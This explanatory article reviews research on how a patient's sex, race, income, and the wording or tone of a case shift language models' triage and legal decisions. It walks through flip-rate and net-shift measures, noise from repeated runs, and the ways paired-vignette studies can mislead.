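# How Wording, Framing and Irrelevant Details Change Language Models' Clinical and Legal Decisions

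## What does it mean for a model's judgment to be inconsistent?

A language model is a program trained on text that answers by predicting likely next words. Hospitals are piloting language models to help sort emergency patients, and researchers have asked them to judge criminal cases, set sentences and apply legal texts. A model's judgment is inconsistent when its answer to a case changes even though nothing that should affect the answer has changed. The answer may change with the patient's sex, the tone of the message or the order of the evidence, or when the model is run twice on the same input.

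*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) tested language models on a message written as if from a patient with two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. The message ended with the patient's age and sex, which varied between versions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each version 30 times. It recommended the emergency room to a 25-year-old man in 29 runs and to a 25-year-old woman in 2. When the patient was 65, it recommended the emergency room every time for both sexes. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash also recommended it to the young man more often than to the young woman (23% against 0%), as did OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini (67% against 7%).

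This may be sex bias. With thirty runs per version, a gap of 29 to 2 is too large to attribute to chance, but the runs cannot settle the harder question of whether sex is relevant to how urgently this patient needs care.

People concerned with military uses of AI also read this research, because military decisions can likewise require someone to rank urgency or apply a rule based on a written report that may be incomplete. Another reason is that there are few open tests of military decisions, while hospitals and courts have records and published standards that researchers can check answers against. How far the civilian results apply to military decisions is a separate question.

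### How a prompt becomes a decision

The prompt is all the text a model receives before answering, including the instructions, the facts of the case and the required answer format. The model splits this text into short pieces called tokens and computes a score for every token that could come next. It converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The "decision" is a token or two somewhere in the answer, such as "ER" or the digit 2. The model computes its scores from the whole prompt, with no separate channel for relevant facts, so the patient's name can affect the decision as well as the patient's blood pressure.

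The temperature setting controls how random the choice of each token is. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, the model picks it with probability proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model would answer "2" 70% of the time and "3" 30% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes about 84 to 16. At temperature 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the answer should be "2" on every run, but in practice it sometimes varies. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a hosted copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at temperature 0 and found that its answers differed between runs in 2.3% of comparisons, probably because of how the serving hardware does its arithmetic.

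Many of the medical tests concern triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. The main scale is the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). Its five levels run from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent), based on how ill the patient is and what resources treatment will need. Lower numbers mean greater urgency, so a model that under-triages a patient, or assigns less urgency than the reference standard calls for, gives a number that is too high.

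Researchers usually test for inconsistency with paired cases. They write a vignette, a short case used to test a decision-maker, and make a second copy that differs only in a detail that should not matter. For *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built 9,346 such pairs from the records of a Boston emergency department. In one pair, Keisha, a 59-year-old woman, has abdominal pain and is breathing 46 times a minute, and DeShawn, a 59-year-old man, has the same complaint and vital signs. The prompt tells the model to act as an experienced triage nurse and give an Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level with a brief justification.

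### Flips, direction and noise

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the model's decision differs between the two versions:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{pairs with different decisions}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

It ignores which way the decisions moved. A directional shift is a tendency of the flips to favour one side, and the net shift measures it:

$$\text{net shift} = \frac{\text{flips against group A} - \text{flips against group B}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

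Repeat-run variation is the difference between a model's answers to exactly the same prompt. It has to be measured separately, by sending that prompt two or more times.

Suppose a researcher tests 100 pairs of prompts that differ only in the patient's sex, and 12 pairs flip. The woman gets the lower urgency in 8 of them and the man in 4. The flip rate is 12%, the ratio is 2 to 1, and the net shift is 4 percentage points against women. Suppose also that identical prompts disagree in 3% of pairs. Then only 9 points of the flip rate can be attributed to the changed detail. The 3 flips expected from noise should split evenly between the two directions, so removing them leaves roughly 6.5 against women and 2.5 against men, a ratio of about 2.6 to 1. Noise therefore inflated the flip rate and pulled the ratio towards parity, but it didn't change the net shift.

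An 8–4 split among 12 flips is also weak evidence of a bias against women. A fair coin tossed 12 times splits at least that unevenly, in one direction or the other, about 39% of the time. If 1,000 pairs produced an 80–40 split, chance would be an implausible explanation.

Real models with similar flip rates can differ in how strongly their flips favor one sex. Young and Matthews ran five models at temperature 0, swapping the patient's sex and first name together. DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped in 12.0% of pairs, and flips that under-triaged the woman outnumbered the reverse by 2.15 to 1, a net shift of about 4 points. Mistral-Small-3.2 flipped slightly more often, in 12.7% of pairs, but its ratio was 0.92, with a confidence interval that included 1. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super also had a ratio of 0.92 but flipped in 43.8% of pairs, so its decisions changed often in both directions, with a small tilt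 against men.

The clearest case of flipping without direction comes from a follow-up in which Young and Matthews changed only the sex and pronouns and kept the name. Gemini-3-Flash changed its answer in 19.2% of pairs, with a ratio of exactly 1.00. When they sent it 499 unchanged vignettes twice, it gave different answers on 2 (0.4%). Part of the 19.2% may come from a change of host, because the altered vignettes appear to have run on a different hosting service from the originals, and replacing a name with another of the same sex and race produced nearly as many flips (18.5%).

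### Why the flip rate alone can mislead

The subtraction in the invented example, 12 minus 3, is a convenient approximation. Bellibatlu and colleagues worked out the exact relation for a yes-or-no decision. Say a model calls a given patient urgent with probability $p_0$ under one description and $p_1$ under the other. Two runs of the same prompt disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, because one run must come out "urgent" and the other not, in either order. The expected flip rate between the two descriptions is then

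$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[2p_0(1-p_0) + 2p_1(1-p_1)\right] + (p_1-p_0)^2$$

The bracketed part is how often repeat runs of the same version disagree, averaged over the two versions. The changed detail adds only the square of its effect on the probability, so a detail that moves the probability by 0.1 adds 0.01, or one percentage point, to the flip rate.

A changed detail can affect a model's decisions even when the flip rate is no higher than the repeat-run rate. For example, a model might call a borderline patient urgent 50% of the time in the original case and 60% of the time after the detail is changed. Its answers to the two versions will then differ 50% of the time, but so will its answers in two runs of the original. A researcher who compared only these two rates would see no effect, although the model now calls ten more such patients in every hundred urgent.

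Something like this seems to have happened with DeepSeek-V3.1. In one condition of their triage audit, Young and Matthews removed the name, age and sex from every vignette, so the two vignettes in each pair were identical. The model still gave different ESI levels in 11.9% of pairs, almost exactly its rate with the details included. If this is repeat-run variation, which the audit itself does not suggest, then the flip rate shows no effect of sex beyond that noise. The ratio does show an effect, since it was 1.00 without the details and 2.15 with them. Removing the details changes the prompt, so 11.9% is only a proxy for the noise in the full version. Even so, it makes the audit's fixed threshold, which treated any flip rate below 5% as chance, seem too low for some models. The finding that all five models exceeded that threshold is therefore less informative than the finding about direction.

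The amount of noise varies too much for a single allowance to work. Bellibatlu and colleagues re-ran identical cases on six models and got disagreement rates from 2.5% to 23.7%. Within one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate was 2.2% for escalating a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution over controlled drugs. Few audits report such a baseline. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) does. Young and Matthews also started both versions of a case from the same random seed (the number that fixes the model's random draws) wherever the service allowed it. Across 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons by race and sex remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. They describe the opioid result as no detected difference rather than proof of no difference, because the smaller of their two studies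 could not rule out gaps of about 20 points.

Another way to deal with noise is to turn off sampling. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) did this so that any change in ESI level could be attributed to a phrase added to the case. This is reasonable if the hospital will run the model the same way, but otherwise the test measures a different system from the one the hospital will use. At temperature 0, a detail that lowers the probability of "urgent" from 52% to 48% changes the answer every time, while one that lowers it from 95% to 60% never does, even though the second effect is far larger.

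The net shift can also miss real effects, either because the sample is too small or because the effects cancel out. In simulations by Bellibatlu and colleagues, a detail that raised the probability of a decision by about ten percentage points in every case produced a statistically significant result 94% of the time with 300 vignettes, but only 15% of the time with 50. When the detail raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the other half, the result was significant in only 5% of simulations even with 300 vignettes, about what chance alone would give. A model could therefore treat women worse in chest pain cases and men worse in back pain cases, and still have a net shift near zero. Studies need to report both measures and break the results down by type of case.

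### Changes that should change the answer

A model that gave the same answer to every case would be useless, even though its flip rate would be zero. A good test therefore includes a positive control, which is a change to a relevant fact that should alter the decision.

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) illustrates this with several cases. In one, a homeowner applies to refinance a mortgage under a rule that requires a credit score of at least 680. The applicant has 672, so the model should deny the application. One version adds a vivid story of hardship. Another adds a passage of similar length about something unrelated, such as a botanical garden, so that extra text alone cannot explain a difference in decisions. Neither addition should change the decision. A further version raises the score to 700, so the model should approve.

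Across eight models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the hardship stories changed approvals by an average of 0.1 points. Decisions flipped in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs (2.9%), with 45% of the flips towards approval and 55% away. The models passed 82.2% of the positive controls. They passed 97% to 100% of the financial and medical controls, so rigidity alone does not explain why the stories had little effect in those cases. They passed only 44% and 55% of the controls for two grade appeals with doubtful paperwork. Their failure to respond to the student's story in those appeals is weaker evidence of good judgment, because they often failed to respond to the evidence too.

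The unrelated passage is as important as the positive control. The open-source triage audit compared a case with an added phrase to the same case with nothing added. That comparison alone can't show whether a change came from the phrase's meaning or from the presence of any extra line. Bellibatlu and colleagues propose adding a sham detail, such as the patient's eye colour, to distinguish the two.

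### Who decides what is irrelevant

To use any of these measures, someone must first decide which details of a case should count. This is a clinical or legal judgment, and people can dispute it.

In Wong's example, a patient's headache symptoms fit idiopathic intracranial hypertension, which is raised pressure around the brain with no evident cause. It is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mostly affects women of childbearing age. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the condition for every 25-year-old, male or female, but for the men it nearly always listed a possible brain mass as well. A doctor could accept that sex changes the likely diagnosis, but Wong argues that it should not change the urgency, because the condition can destroy a patient's sight and both possibilities call for prompt investigation. The argument is persuasive but limited, because it rests on a single set of symptoms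 and Wong did not ask clinicians what they would have done. Many of the answers that recommended an ordinary appointment for women also called for "urgent evaluation".

Researchers rule out in advance cases where the detail they would change can legitimately matter. Young and Matthews left 22 vignettes unpaired in their triage audit because swapping the patient's sex makes no sense for complaints such as pregnancy or prostate trouble. In a later extension to immigration law, Chun and Elkins dropped rules with waivers or rebuttable presumptions, since a hardship story that a loan officer must ignore can be a proper legal ground in an immigration case.

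Bellibatlu and colleagues go further and list, for each patient characteristic and each decision, which direction of difference a clinician could defend. For a patient with limited English, for example, they count earlier follow-up as defensible but not later follow-up. They count no difference in pain relief or urgency as defensible when it is based on insurance status. The list is deliberately one-sided, because excusing differences in both directions would excuse the disparities the test is meant to find. The researchers wrote the list themselves, and no independent clinician has assessed it yet.

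Rewording can also change the facts of a case, in ways that are less obvious. "Patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" mean opposite things, so a model that answers them differently is not being inconsistent. But the sentences share most of their words, and Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* that the usual software for comparing sentences can rate them as close in meaning. They therefore keep a rewording only if each version logically implies the other, then have a second model judge the remaining pairs and a clinical expert audit them.

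## Does a patient's sex, race or income change the medical advice?

A patient's sex, race or income often changes the advice, but the patients favoured vary by model, and some models show no detectable effect. The pain study of 17 models described above found no significant difference by race or sex, and a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, found no effect of race or gender.

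The largest test, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, April 2025), used 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented, and wrote up each one with 32 different patient descriptions. The symptoms stayed the same while details such as race, sexuality, income or housing changed. Nine models produced 1.7 million recommendations. According to *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a digest from CODEX, a diagnostic research centre at the University of California, San Francisco, the models were much more likely to send patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluation, even when nothing clinical called for it. For some LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended a mental health assessment at least six times as often as the case warranted, a figure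 that also appears in Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making*. They recommended MRI and CT scans far more often for patients labelled as high-income than for those labelled low-income.

The models recommended more urgent care for Black and unhoused patients but fewer scans for poorer patients, so disadvantaged patients did not always get less care. More care can still do harm, because invasive procedures carry risks and a psychiatric referral can delay the diagnosis of a physical illness. Some labels are easier to defend as relevant than others. A doctor might reasonably watch an unhoused patient for longer because that patient has nowhere to recover, but it is hard to think of a medical reason why a high earner needs a scan more than a poorer patient with the same symptoms.

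### Swapping the sex in emergency records

In *EQUITRIAGE* (May 2026), Young and Matthews changed fewer details and controlled them more tightly. They sampled 9,368 of 407,428 adult visits to the Boston emergency department, balancing the sample across the five urgency levels and eight kinds of complaint. The age, sex, vital signs, complaint and medications in each vignette came from the record. The records contain no names, so the researchers added a first name typical of the patient's sex and race. They then made copies with the patient's sex swapped and a new name from the same racial group, which brought the total to 18,714 vignettes. The five models rated all of them under four prompts, and the results below are for the plainest prompt.

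| Model | Flip rate | Flips against women for each flip against men (95% interval) | Net shift | Flip rate on identical text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 (1.90–2.44) | 4.4 points against women | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 (1.19–1.52) | 1.7 points against women | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 (0.98–1.27) | 0.5 points against women | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 (0.82–1.03) | 0.5 points against men | 13.5% |
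| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 (0.87–0.98) | 1.8 points against men | 63.5% |

The net shift is $f(r-1)/(r+1)$, where $f$ is the flip rate and $r$ is the ratio from the two preceding columns. The last column comes from the condition that leaves out name, age and sex, which is a rough proxy for the variation between repeat runs.

DeepSeek and Gemini under-triaged women. For GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral, the ratio's interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no tilt. As a share of all pairs, Nemotron's tilt against men is about as large as Gemini's tilt against women, even though Nemotron's ratio (0.92) is much closer to 1 than Gemini's (1.34). The ratio understates Nemotron's tilt because its answers are noisy, and noise adds flips in both directions, which pulls the ratio toward 1. Only Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano had flip rates well above what identical text produced, so only their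 flip rates are good evidence of a response to the patient's sex and name.

These overall figures average over large differences by complaint and age. Among chest pain patients, DeepSeek's flips went against the woman 91 times and against the man 10 times, and Gemini's ratio of flips against women to flips against men was 4.83. For psychiatric complaints, the ratios were 1.45 for DeepSeek and 1.20 for Gemini. Gemini's ratio rose from 0.91 among patients under 45, a very slight lean against men, to more than 2 among those 65 and over. GPT-4.1-Nano, which looks balanced overall, went from 0.80 in the youngest group to 1.68 in the oldest. Young and Matthews point out that a well-known disparity in human care has the opposite age pattern, since women's excess risk of dying in hospital after a heart attack is largest among the young. Deaths and triage decisions are only loosely comparable, but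 the contrast is a reason not to assume that a model's bias matches the one documented in hospitals.

### Is it the name or the sex?

In their follow-up, Young and Matthews tested both Gemini and DeepSeek, changing only the patient's sex or only the name. To change only the name, they replaced Keisha with Aaliyah, a name typical of the same sex and race.

DeepSeek's flip rate was 11.0% when only the sex changed, 9.9% when only the name changed and 12.0% for the full swap. All three are close to its rate on identical text, so the direction of the flips is more informative. Changing the sex alone produced a net shift of about 2.4 points against women (a ratio of 1.57), compared with 4.4 points for the full swap. Replacing one woman's name with another's had no directional effect (a ratio of 1.02). A name that matches the stated sex therefore seems to strengthen DeepSeek's response to that sex.

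Changing the sex alone flipped 19.2% of Gemini's decisions and changing the name alone flipped 18.5%, but changing both flipped only 11.7%. Young and Matthews suggest that a matching name reinforces the patient's sex and makes the model's answer more stable, whereas "Keisha, male" gives it conflicting information. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) gives this idea some support. The study used French hospital records that give the patient's sex both in a separate field and in the wording of the notes. Editing only the notes changed 18.7% of its model's decisions, while editing both changed 8.4%.

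But a mixed signal cannot explain why replacing Keisha with Aaliyah produced almost as many flips, because nothing in that version conflicts. It also cannot explain the 18.0% in a third version, which removed the name and sex but kept the age. The change of hosting service from Ollama Cloud to OpenRouter would explain all three results. Gemini's answers were very consistent within each service, but they may still differ between services. DeepSeek ran on one service throughout and shows no such jump, though random variation in its answers could hide a small one.

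The researchers could check this with data they already have. They ran their repeat test of unaltered vignettes on OpenRouter, and comparing those answers with Ollama Cloud's answers to the same text would show how many flips come from the change of service alone. They do not report that comparison. Without it, the 19.2% is not a usable estimate of how much the patient's sex changes Gemini's decisions. The finding that changing only the sex produced no tilt (1.00) is somewhat more reliable, because a change of service should add flips in both directions, but it comes from the same mismatched comparison.

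### What a model learns from nurses

In the Bordeaux study, Guerra-Adames and colleagues used a model to study whether a patient's sex affected nurses' triage decisions, rather than to test the model itself. They trained Mistral NeMo 12B to reproduce the urgency levels that nurses at Bordeaux University Hospital had recorded, then swapped the patient's sex in 72,444 records it had not seen. If the trained model assigns different urgency levels to the two versions, it probably learned to do so from the nurses' decisions. Its agreement with the nurses was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, within the 0.61 to 0.81 range reported for human triage staff agreeing with each other.

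On Bordeaux records, the female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get a less urgent level. On Boston records, the gap was 2.2 points. Both gaps are statistically significant but small. The average difference in Bordeaux was about a hundredth of one urgency level. It was largest for patients of intermediate urgency and negligible for the most critical patients, whose correct level is usually obvious.

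In the Bordeaux records, the tilt was concentrated in patients assessed by female nurses and was close to zero in those assessed by male nurses. The team's earlier paper, *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), reported the same pattern with four models, along with a larger tilt for patients reporting more pain and a smaller one for experienced nurses. There is no obvious reason why a bias originating in the models would vary with the nurse's sex and experience, so these results suggest that the tilt came from the records. They are still indirect evidence about what happens at the bedside. A nurse who takes a woman's pain less seriously may also record it less fully, and swapping the patient's sex afterwards doesn't change those notes, so the method could miss part of any human bias.

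### Why equal averages can hide changed decisions

A hospital might check for bias by comparing the average urgency level, or the share of patients rated urgent, for women and men. Nemotron would pass easily, because the shares of women and men it placed in the two most urgent levels differed by only 0.7 percentage points. Yet 43.8% of its decisions changed when the patient's sex and name did.

Flips in opposite directions also largely cancelled out in the Boston part of the Guerra-Adames study. Of every 100 male patients whose records the researchers rewrote as female, about 15 got a less urgent level and 13 a more urgent one. The net change is 2 in 100, but the model changed the urgency level for about 28. Some of these flips are probably noise unrelated to sex, but a patient who waits too long because of one is harmed either way, even if someone else is seen sooner.

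Even a test that counts every flip can miss some bias. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 paper on clinical evaluation, points out that bias can appear in a model's explanation while its final answer stays the same. Its example is a model that adds assumptions about whether a patient will take medication, or how they feel pain, once it learns the patient's background. A doctor who reads the explanation may then treat the patient differently.

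### Sex and race combined

Looking at sex or race alone can also hide differences that depend on both. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, took cases from a small public sample of the Boston records and wrote 12 versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial groups. For the same clinical facts, GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average urgency level of 2.38 and white men 3.05. Claude 3 Sonnet rated women as more urgent than men overall, but the gap was about 0.45 of a level for Asian patients and 0.10 for white patients.

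Under the ordinary prompt, a patient's sex had a statistically significant effect in three models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet). All three gave women the more urgent level, the opposite of what DeepSeek and the Bordeaux model did. No model favoured white men most, but they were not always the least favoured, as GPT-4o gave American Indian patients the lowest urgency. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, an OpenAI model built to reason before answering, showed no significant differences. Because the preferences run against the usual disparities in healthcare, Lee and colleagues suspect that they come from later training meant to make models behave acceptably, but they did not test this.

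### Clues instead of labels

Real notes often reveal a patient's background without stating it. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, added one sentence at a time to 220 Boston records and asked GPT-4o-mini for an urgency level. The sentences covered 32 topics, such as insurance, housing, missed appointments and time in jail, each in a favourable and an unfavourable form. For about three quarters of the topics, the two forms produced significantly different average levels. For some, both forms moved the level in the same direction, so mentioning the topic seemed to matter more than whether the sentence was favourable.

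Zhang also shows how such a clue can lead to racial differences in urgency ratings. GPT-4o-mini treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity. Among patients with the same recorded urgency in the Boston data, white patients were more likely than Black patients to arrive by ambulance. A model could therefore rate white patients as more urgent without using race.

The study's weakness is that many of the clues could be medically relevant. A patient who left hospital within the past two weeks, or who has put off care because of its cost, may well be sicker than one who has not. The ambulance sentence also mentioned a delay in finding transport, while in its counterpart the patient recognised the symptoms promptly and arrived by car. The results show that GPT-4o-mini responds to social details, but not how much of that response is a mistake.

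Different clues about a person also have different effects. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares first names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels as ways of conveying who a user is, and reports that the choice changes the conclusion about bias. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) examined how gender interacts with 13 other facts in patient records and found the most notable interaction with occupation. Passing a test with "Black male" written in the prompt therefore does not show that a model is safe when the prompt contains a name, a job or a dialect instead.

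### Could a different answer be the right one?

The main objection to all of these tests is that sex, age and sometimes ancestry change the probability of disease, so two patients with identical symptoms may need different advice. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) argues that equal rates are a doubtful standard in medicine, because conditions are often more common in some groups than in others.

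The objection is easiest to assess with numbers. For a disease $D$ and symptoms $s$ that are equally typical of it in both sexes,

$$\frac{P(D\mid s,\text{sex})}{P(\text{not }D\mid s,\text{sex})}=\frac{P(s\mid D)}{P(s\mid \text{not }D)}\times\frac{P(D\mid \text{sex})}{P(\text{not }D\mid \text{sex})}$$

A difference in the probability of disease between men and women justifies different advice only when the threshold for acting falls between the two probabilities. Suppose that 10% of male patients and 5% of female patients have a disease, and that its symptoms are four times as likely in people who have it as in people who don't. The probability of disease is then about 31% for a man with those symptoms and 17% for a woman. If doctors should send anyone above 20% to the emergency room, the man should go and the woman need not. If the threshold is 10%, because the disease is dangerous and checking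 is cheap, both should go.

Guerra-Adames and colleagues argue that paired cases deal with the objection. Each pair is one case in two versions, so it doesn't matter if the men who come to an emergency department are sicker on average than the women. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the stronger objection that sex changes what the same symptoms mean. The two patients in the example above have identical symptoms but different probabilities.

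The objection is strongest for Wong's headache experiment. The gap between the sexes disappeared at age 65 in all three models, and idiopathic intracranial hypertension is rare at that age, so the models seem to be using a real fact about who gets the disease. At 38, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the emergency room for everyone, Gemini 3.5 Flash for a third of the men and none of the women, and GPT-5.4-mini for 93% of men and 73% of women, a gap that could be chance. When Wong left out the 38-year-old patient's sex, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude recommended the emergency room every time.

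Wong's explanation is that the models give women the milder diagnosis and lower the urgency to match. The data fit this only loosely. Claude gave the milder diagnosis to 26 of 30 women aged 38 but still sent all of them to the emergency room. Gemini mentioned a possible mass or tumour for 87% of the 25-year-old women but sent none of them to the emergency room. Whatever the mechanism, urgency should depend on the danger of waiting as well as on the more likely diagnosis.

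One way round the problem is to use clear-cut cases in which every patient should get the same treatment. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) uses one such set, Q-Pain, in which every patient should receive pain medication whatever their race or gender, so any difference is an error. But these cases don't test decisions about borderline patients, where background has the most room to influence the outcome.

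Comparing models also helps show whether they are responding to real differences in risk, because if they all were, they should lean the same way on the same cases. On the Boston vignettes, DeepSeek leaned against women and Nemotron leaned slightly against men, and it is hard to see how both could be right. The preference for Native Hawaiian women has no known medical explanation and does not appear in every model. Agreement between models would prove less than disagreement does, because they could all have learned the same mistake from the same texts.

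Researchers can also remove the patient's sex and see whether the model gets worse. When Guerra-Adames and colleagues retrained their model on Boston records with all signs of sex removed, the gap between male and female patients fell from 0.033 of a level to almost nothing, and agreement with the nurses rose slightly, from 0.603 to 0.627. This counts against the objection because, on average, the model did not need to know a patient's sex to predict the nurse's decision, though sex could still be useful for particular complaints. The test also measures the model against the nurses' decisions, which may be biased.

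Patients' actual outcomes are a better standard. Young and Matthews checked whether the hospital had admitted the patient behind each vignette. If DeepSeek were wrongly placing women at level 3 when they belonged at level 2, the women at level 3 should be sicker than the men there, and the hospital should have admitted more of them. It had admitted 43% of each group. Equal rates are consistent with an unbiased model, but the check is too coarse to detect a tilt of this size. The hospital had admitted about 58% of the patients DeepSeek placed at level 2, so if one in twenty of the women at level 3 belonged at level 2, the women's admission rate at level 3 would be less than one percentage point higher. Also, doctors decide whom to admit, and they may share the bias.

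A more decisive study would give a model the same records with and without the patient's sex and compare how well it predicts an outcome that depends less on a doctor's opinion, such as a heart attack confirmed by a blood test. The study would have to compare each complaint separately, because knowing the patient's sex may improve predictions for chest pain but not for a broken wrist.

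## Does the way a patient's case is told change the medical advice?

The way a patient's case is told changes the medical advice given by most of the models researchers have tested, although some of the most striking examples change more than the wording. Framing means presenting a case differently, for example in tone, emphasis or order, without changing the relevant facts. Typing a message in capitals keeps the facts the same, but freer rewording can change them, and then a different answer may be right.

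### Typos, capitals and an anxious tone

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested nine changes to patient messages that were meant to preserve the medical content. The messages came from 61 cancer cases, each an invented patient summary with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions posted on Reddit. Conditions specific to one sex were excluded. Simple code added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or put the text in all capitals or all lower case. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, made the other four changes, which were using an uncertain tone, using colourful language, swapping the patient's sex and removing every sign of it. The changes imitate particular kinds of patient, such as someone with limited English or little computer experience (typos and extra spaces) or someone anxious about their health (uncertain tone).

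OpenAI's GPT-4, a large and a small Llama 3 model, and the medical model Palmyra-Med each answered every version three times at a temperature of 0.7. All four models date from 2024 or earlier. Llama 3 8B then recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other clinical resource.

The table shows the results for the home-care question, averaged over the four models. Both columns show increases over the researchers' baseline, which is how much the answers varied when the models were given the unaltered message repeatedly.

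| Change to the message | Made by | Answers that changed (points above baseline) | Switches to home care (points above baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | Llama 3 8B | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Uncertain tone | Llama 3 8B | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Sex swapped | Llama 3 8B | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Sex removed | Llama 3 8B | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Typos | Code | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) |
| Exclamation marks | Code | 6.8 | 3.5 |
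| Extra spaces | Code | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| All lower case | Code | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| All capitals | Code | 5.4 | 3.6 |

By the flip-rate formula given earlier, an excess of 7 points could mean that the advice switched completely for 7% of the messages, or that the probability of home-care advice moved by about 26 points for every message (0.26² ≈ 0.07). Advice about seeing a clinician changed less often, at 1 to 5 points above baseline.

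Clinicians supplied reference answers for 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit cases. In those cases, the altered messages raised the rate of wrongly switching a patient to home care by about 2 to 6 percentage points. Overall accuracy did not change, so the models presumably recommended unnecessary care less often.

The changes made by code are the best evidence here that style alone matters, because capitals and extra spaces can't alter a medical fact, though a typo in a drug name or dose could. The larger figures for tone are weaker evidence because those rewrites may also have changed the content. The colourful messages were 10% to 15% longer than the originals, and a patient who says they "might" have chest pain is reporting something slightly different from one who says they have it. The researchers checked the rewrites by hand, which should catch gross errors but might miss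 small changes in meaning.

Women fared worse than men after most of the changes. The models more often stopped advising women to see a clinician, including when the reference answer called for a visit, and extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for women. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed the signs of each patient's sex, asked each model to guess it and grouped the patients by the guess. But the women and men in these datasets are different people with different illnesses, so the women's cases may have been closer to borderline, where any change to the text is more likely to change the answer. A better test would make a copy of each case with the patient's sex swapped, then add the spaces to both versions.

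The study also measured diagnosis in conversation, using 1,333 exam-style cases with a language model playing the patient. Because clinicians had written these cases, the researchers left out the two changes of tone. The other seven changes reduced the share of correct diagnoses by an average of 7.6 percentage points in a multi-turn conversation and 7.5 points when the model read the written case. These reductions are practically the same, although Gourabathina and colleagues describe the problem as amplified in conversation.

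The losses are also oddly similar. On the written cases, accuracy fell by 7.7 points with the patient's sex changed, 7.0 with typos and 8.0 with capitals. These changes have little in common, so part of the loss may come from something else that all the altered runs shared. A control edit, such as replacing one neutral word with another, would have helped to rule that out.

### Checking that the meaning stays the same

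When a rewrite changes more than spacing and capitals, someone has to check that it still means the same thing. Alkaeed and colleagues, whose two-way implication test the first section described, checked this most carefully. GPT-4o-mini reworded 200 multiple-choice medical questions in ten ways each, with instructions not to change numbers, negations, timing, severity or drugs. A rewrite passed the implication test if at least two of three checking models accepted it. The test removed 224 of the 2,000 rewrites, and later reviews left 1,761.

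The team gave these to 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far smaller than the leading commercial models. The team read each answer from the probabilities of the five answer letters, so random sampling did not affect the results. The models changed their answers on 7% to 17% of the rewrites, depending on the model and the question set. For 15% to 37% of the questions, at least one rewrite turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse.

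Recasting the question and translating clinical terms into everyday language changed the most answers, while spelling out abbreviations and switching to the passive voice changed few. The sensitivity to everyday language matters most for services that patients use directly, since few patients use clinical terms such as "dyspnoea" for shortness of breath. Extra medical training made no consistent difference to stability. A model's confidence often stayed about the same when its answer changed, so it was a poor warning of instability. Some of the instability came from compressing the models to save memory. At full precision, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 3% of the rewrites in one question set, compared with 7% when compressed.

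*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) used a weaker check of whether rewording preserved meaning. Software replaced medical terms with supposed synonyms, keeping the candidates whose numerical representations were most similar to the original. One swap replaced "auscultation", listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument. Rewrites of sentence structure could also replace a term with a merely related one. Alkaeed concedes that similarity scores can miss clinically important differences.

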